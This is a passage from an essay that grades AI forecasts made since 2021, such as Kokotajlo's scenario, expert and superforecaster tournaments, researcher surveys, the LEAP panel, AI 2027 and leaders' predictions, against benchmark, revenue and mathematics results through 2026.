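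The way reviewers grade forecasts also favors fast-moving fields. Albright's experts and Kott and Perconti's both judged whether something had arrived by a certain year, and rapid progress makes up for large mistakes about quantity. Suppose a forecaster thinks a product will become practical once a technology is ten times as good as it is now, but the technology really has to be 40 times as good. The product will be four years late if the technology doubles in quality every two years, but 70 years late if it improves by 2% a year. Over a horizon of 33 years, a forecast with this fourfold mistake could easily pass in the first case but would almost certainly fail in the second.

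The high scores for computing are therefore compatible with the finding that faster technologies are noisier. Kahn and Wiener only had to predict that businesses would use computers widely by 2000. If they had had to predict how many computers there would be, or how powerful, some of their largest errors might have been in computing, just as some of the IEA's were in solar power.

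## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 turned out

AI progress sped up while people were forecasting it, so AI forecasts made since 2021 test the effect of acceleration more directly than Kahn and Wiener's list or the IEA's solar projections do. Many of the forecasters also gave numbers, dates and probabilities, which makes their forecasts harder to grade too generously.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

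Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He revisited it in his 2026 interview with Asterisk.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | Happened |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chip restrictions | Happened, starting in 2022 |
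| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | The shortage continued, and most new factories were late |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and political groups split into separate internets | Much less than he expected |
| 2025 | Companies make models work longer on each answer instead of making them bigger | Mostly happened |
| 2025 | Companies create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy* | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research |
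| 2026 | AI assistants become useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Happened, with more than a billion users |

Kokotajlo says he worked out the technical steps by asking what engineers could obviously do next with a model that predicts text, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. Some of his misses were also technical or industrial. He overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but processing the images would be very expensive and bring in little revenue. He admits he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business.

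In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be moderating their sites in favor of the left. Kokotajlo expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, and he expected their opponents to build an internet of their own. Instead, the companies lost interest in taking sides or changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't certain because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

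Kokotajlo's story has a very good record for one covering five years, though nobody scored every statement in it. He and his interviewer discussed only selected passages. Outside graders might judge the story less favorably, since they rated Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly than he did.

### Experts and superforecasters

Between 2021 and 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. AI experts and superforecasters expected far too little progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They had given very little probability to a MATH score as high as the one AI achieved. By the second year the experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best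 calibrated, so people could have foreseen more of this progress than most forecasters did.

In a separate Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. About 70% of the final forecasts beat an uninformed guess that spread its probability evenly, so forecasting AI was possible, but it was hard. The average score was about a third of the average for all the numerical questions Metaculus had resolved.

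The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest comparison of experts with superforecasters, began in 2022. It asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and encouraged them to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

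| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 25% | 10% |

The experts were more accurate on every row, but they may simply have expected more change of every kind. In climate technology, they expected more change than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

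Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of a group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

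Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of global catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament's results are very little help in deciding whose forecasts about the distant future to believe.

### The mathematics forecast for 2054

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, for the fourth time since 2016, and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

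The median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The effort reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

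The median forecast of 2054, made 21 months before the event, was off by about 28 years. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, that median implies a chance of about 4% that AI would succeed in the first 21 months. The result should therefore have surprised them greatly, but their forecast didn't rule it out.

The survey's answers also conflict with each other. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. Mathematics is one of those tasks, so AI that had reached this level should not need another 12 years to solve a famous problem. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098, though such machines could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why those two dates differ so much, but suggests that wording and definitions are part of the reason.

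Researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2061. The forecast date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. These dates have varied with recent news and with the exact question asked, so any one of them is a weak basis for planning.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked people to make forecasts about AI for 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and X posts. The participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

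| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
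| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate, with one too high, two too low and two almost exactly right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence. The median forecasts did not follow this pattern, though people sometimes describe the whole survey that way.

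The FrontierMath result looks better than it should, because OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, while the survey was still open. The model scored 24%, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Later participants raised their forecasts. The final median of 40% shows that people could extend the trend after seeing the jump, but most of them had not predicted it.

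The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Part of it came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. The rest came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.52 on the 0-to-2 scale, slightly worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge how well participants forecast such decisions, but they clearly did worse on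 these than on the benchmark questions.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the earlier tournament, one year of results couldn't show whose long-range forecast was right.

### The LEAP panel and forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a fixed panel, known as LEAP, in 2025 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second round had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts came from computer science, industry, economics and policy research.

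Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected more progress than most of the panel did. The experts' medians were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Forecast of FrontierMath | Made | For | Forecast score | Actual score |
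|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median before o3 | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Under 24% | 41% |
| AI Digest survey, final median | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Todd | August 2025 | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| LEAP experts, median | 2025 | 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | End of 2026 | About 80% | 94% by September |

Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest participants' median forecast for the end of 2025, although he made his several months later. The participants were an unusual group who followed AI closely, so Todd could have done better with public information. He says he erred partly because he hadn't appreciated that steady progress can multiply a low score, so that going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as from 2% to 4%. He also didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024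 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

Splitting the difference in this way was reasonable, but it guaranteed an error. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 couldn't tell whether time horizons would double every seven months or every four. Over the next 18 months, they would grow about 6-fold if they doubled every seven months and 23-fold if they doubled every four. A forecast of 12-fold, midway between the two in doublings, would be wrong by about a factor of two whichever trend continued.

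The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons in spring 2026. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That implies a doubling time of seven months, the same as METR's estimate from March 2025, although METR's newer estimates were much shorter. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

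The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for reaching eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from May, it would have passed eight hours before the end of 2026. Both medians therefore implied that progress would soon slow down a lot.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, proved too low even sooner. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 14%, but AI reached 33% shortly after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the end of 2025, AI had reached 53%.

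LEAP experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, that is about 6% for the first year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. LEAP participants who gave low figures partly reasoned from base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate that gives about a 9% chance of another solution in any period of two years and four months. That rate is a sensible starting point when nothing has changed, but it contains no information about what AI can do. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

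Forecasts of AI revenue and use were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

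Cotra's forecasts for 2026 had more mixed results. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI would do about four of the first five and one of the others. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably created a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, AI had proved results worthy of a leading mathematics journal but perhaps couldn't yet write the paper by itself, and it was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

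Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. This was a rough impression from ten tasks, which she graded with help from AI. She also forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was clearly too low. Her original forecast seems to have been close, since METR's November figure was up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

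### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The February 2026 estimate that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* is an average. The AI Futures Project found that the pace varied a lot between measures.

| Measure | Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
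| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate | Well behind, mostly because the project lowered that estimate |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A chart with an error in it | 66% of the chart's pace, or 104% of the pace in a corrected version |

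The time horizon could therefore count as far behind or slightly ahead, and the project says the fair figure is somewhere in between. The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories of predictions gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which is less informative about what AI can do.

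That choice noticeably changes the dates. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive 23 months later. The coder would arrive in about March 2028 at 65% of the forecast pace, or in July 2027 at 84%.

Most of the story's qualitative claims about 2025 were right. For example, it said that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, that ordinary people would make little use of assistants that could order food, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Some claims were easy to get right, such as that companies would train models to follow a written set of rules, which they were already doing.

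By August 2026 events were catching up with the scenario in *AI 2027*. The project's new estimate was about 75%, within the 70–90% range given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's rate at about $65 billion. The research speed-up changed most. It was among the measures furthest behind in February, but by November the project thought it was five months ahead.

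### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many others did the same because reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organize an event. In 2026 the project moved its dates earlier three times. The table gives median dates for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers.

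| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model in which research gets harder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive new models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and on revenue |
| November 2026 | Not later than 2027 | Not later than 2027 | METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in pace |

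The last row is an inference. In November the forecasters gave dates for a later stage, when AI does AI research better than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All of them thought AI would probably reach that stage in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work would exist before 2028.

Each change depended partly on judgment. AI Futures Project reports that in April Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. His new estimate at the time was that the horizon doubles every four months, and at that rate this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

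A forecaster who learns something important should change the forecast, even by a lot. Predictable revisions are a failure, though, because someone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now. The next revision should therefore be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. The project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. Three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so the 2026 changes are weak evidence that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

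In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so his new view is well within it. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he gave only a 10% chance that the coder would arrive by June 2027. Three months later he thought an AI more advanced than the coder would probably arrive in 2027. That is a very large change, though his earlier range didn't exclude his new view.

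The project's model did worse. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. In August the forecasters had also said that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods of predicting the Automated Coder gave similar dates, but this agreement gave little protection against a surprise that affected all three methods.

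An event with a 4% chance may have happened, or METR's estimate may be too high. A forecaster who fully trusted the model would have leaned toward the second explanation. If METR's report was ten times as likely when AI had sped up research at least 1.7-fold as when it had not, the report would raise the probability of such a speed-up from 4% to only about 29%. The forecasters moved much further than that, so they evidently trusted METR's report more than their own model. That seems reasonable, since METR had seen private data and the model had already needed several corrections.

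The forecasters haven't settled what was wrong with the model, but they still used it for one of their new forecasts. They kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and half of those had the superhuman researcher arriving by February 2027. That date deserves little weight, because those simulations are a small and unusual part of a model that its makers think is mistaken. Simpler extrapolations made without these simulations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They give the move toward 2027 some independent support, although most of that support depends on the recent trend continuing.

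The date changes look like proper updating, but the under-4% figure seems to leave out the chance that the model itself was wrong. Nardo's explanation, that politics now matters more, doesn't fit this case, because the surprise was the speed of research.

### Yearly predictions and company leaders

The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

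These predictions are useful because the horizon has stayed at one year while AI has sped up. Of the 22 made from 2018 to 2020, 12 (55%) were hits, compared with 21 of the 47 (45%) made since 2021. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the questions are new each year, so they may have become harder. The record doesn't show that one-year predictions have become much less reliable.

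In an earlier count that gave half credit for partial hits, predictions about the AI industry scored 75%, policy 67%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised either score by 25 points.

Many of the misses were about timing. One prediction from 2018 was that Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It was a miss in 2019, but chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. Other predictions were right about the trend but wrong about the company, or were for deals that never closed.

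AI company leaders have mostly erred by predicting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts among their misses Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so their success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate leaders are in general.

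Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to assume that anything promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Anyone who grades these predictions only by their deadlines will still mark most of them wrong. Todd's rule fits claims about capability better than vaguer ones about AI's place in society. It is also too early to use the rule to judge Amodei's claim, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, that AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

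### Which claims held up

Forecasts of the next technical step were the most accurate. Kokotajlo predicted models that reason in writing and then act as agents, *AI 2027* was mostly right about what 2025 would be like, and Todd correctly expected the main ways of improving AI to keep working. Forecasts of how much AI would improve, and when, were less accurate. Most experts, superforecasters and members of the public underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders and *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated it, although *AI 2027* underestimated revenue.

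Forecasters often erred in the opposite direction on wider social effects, expecting more AI propaganda and more public concern than they saw, but people who expected the economy to carry on much as before were right. These are all short-range results, and although the economy has barely changed by 2026, it could still change quickly later.

The underestimates are also not fully independent, because reasoning models and the breakthrough in mathematics affected nearly all of them. A dozen failures may therefore come from two surprises. A forecaster who raised every later forecast to compensate for the underestimates of 2021 to 2024 would have done well on mathematics in 2026, but would have made an even larger error on SWE-bench in 2025.
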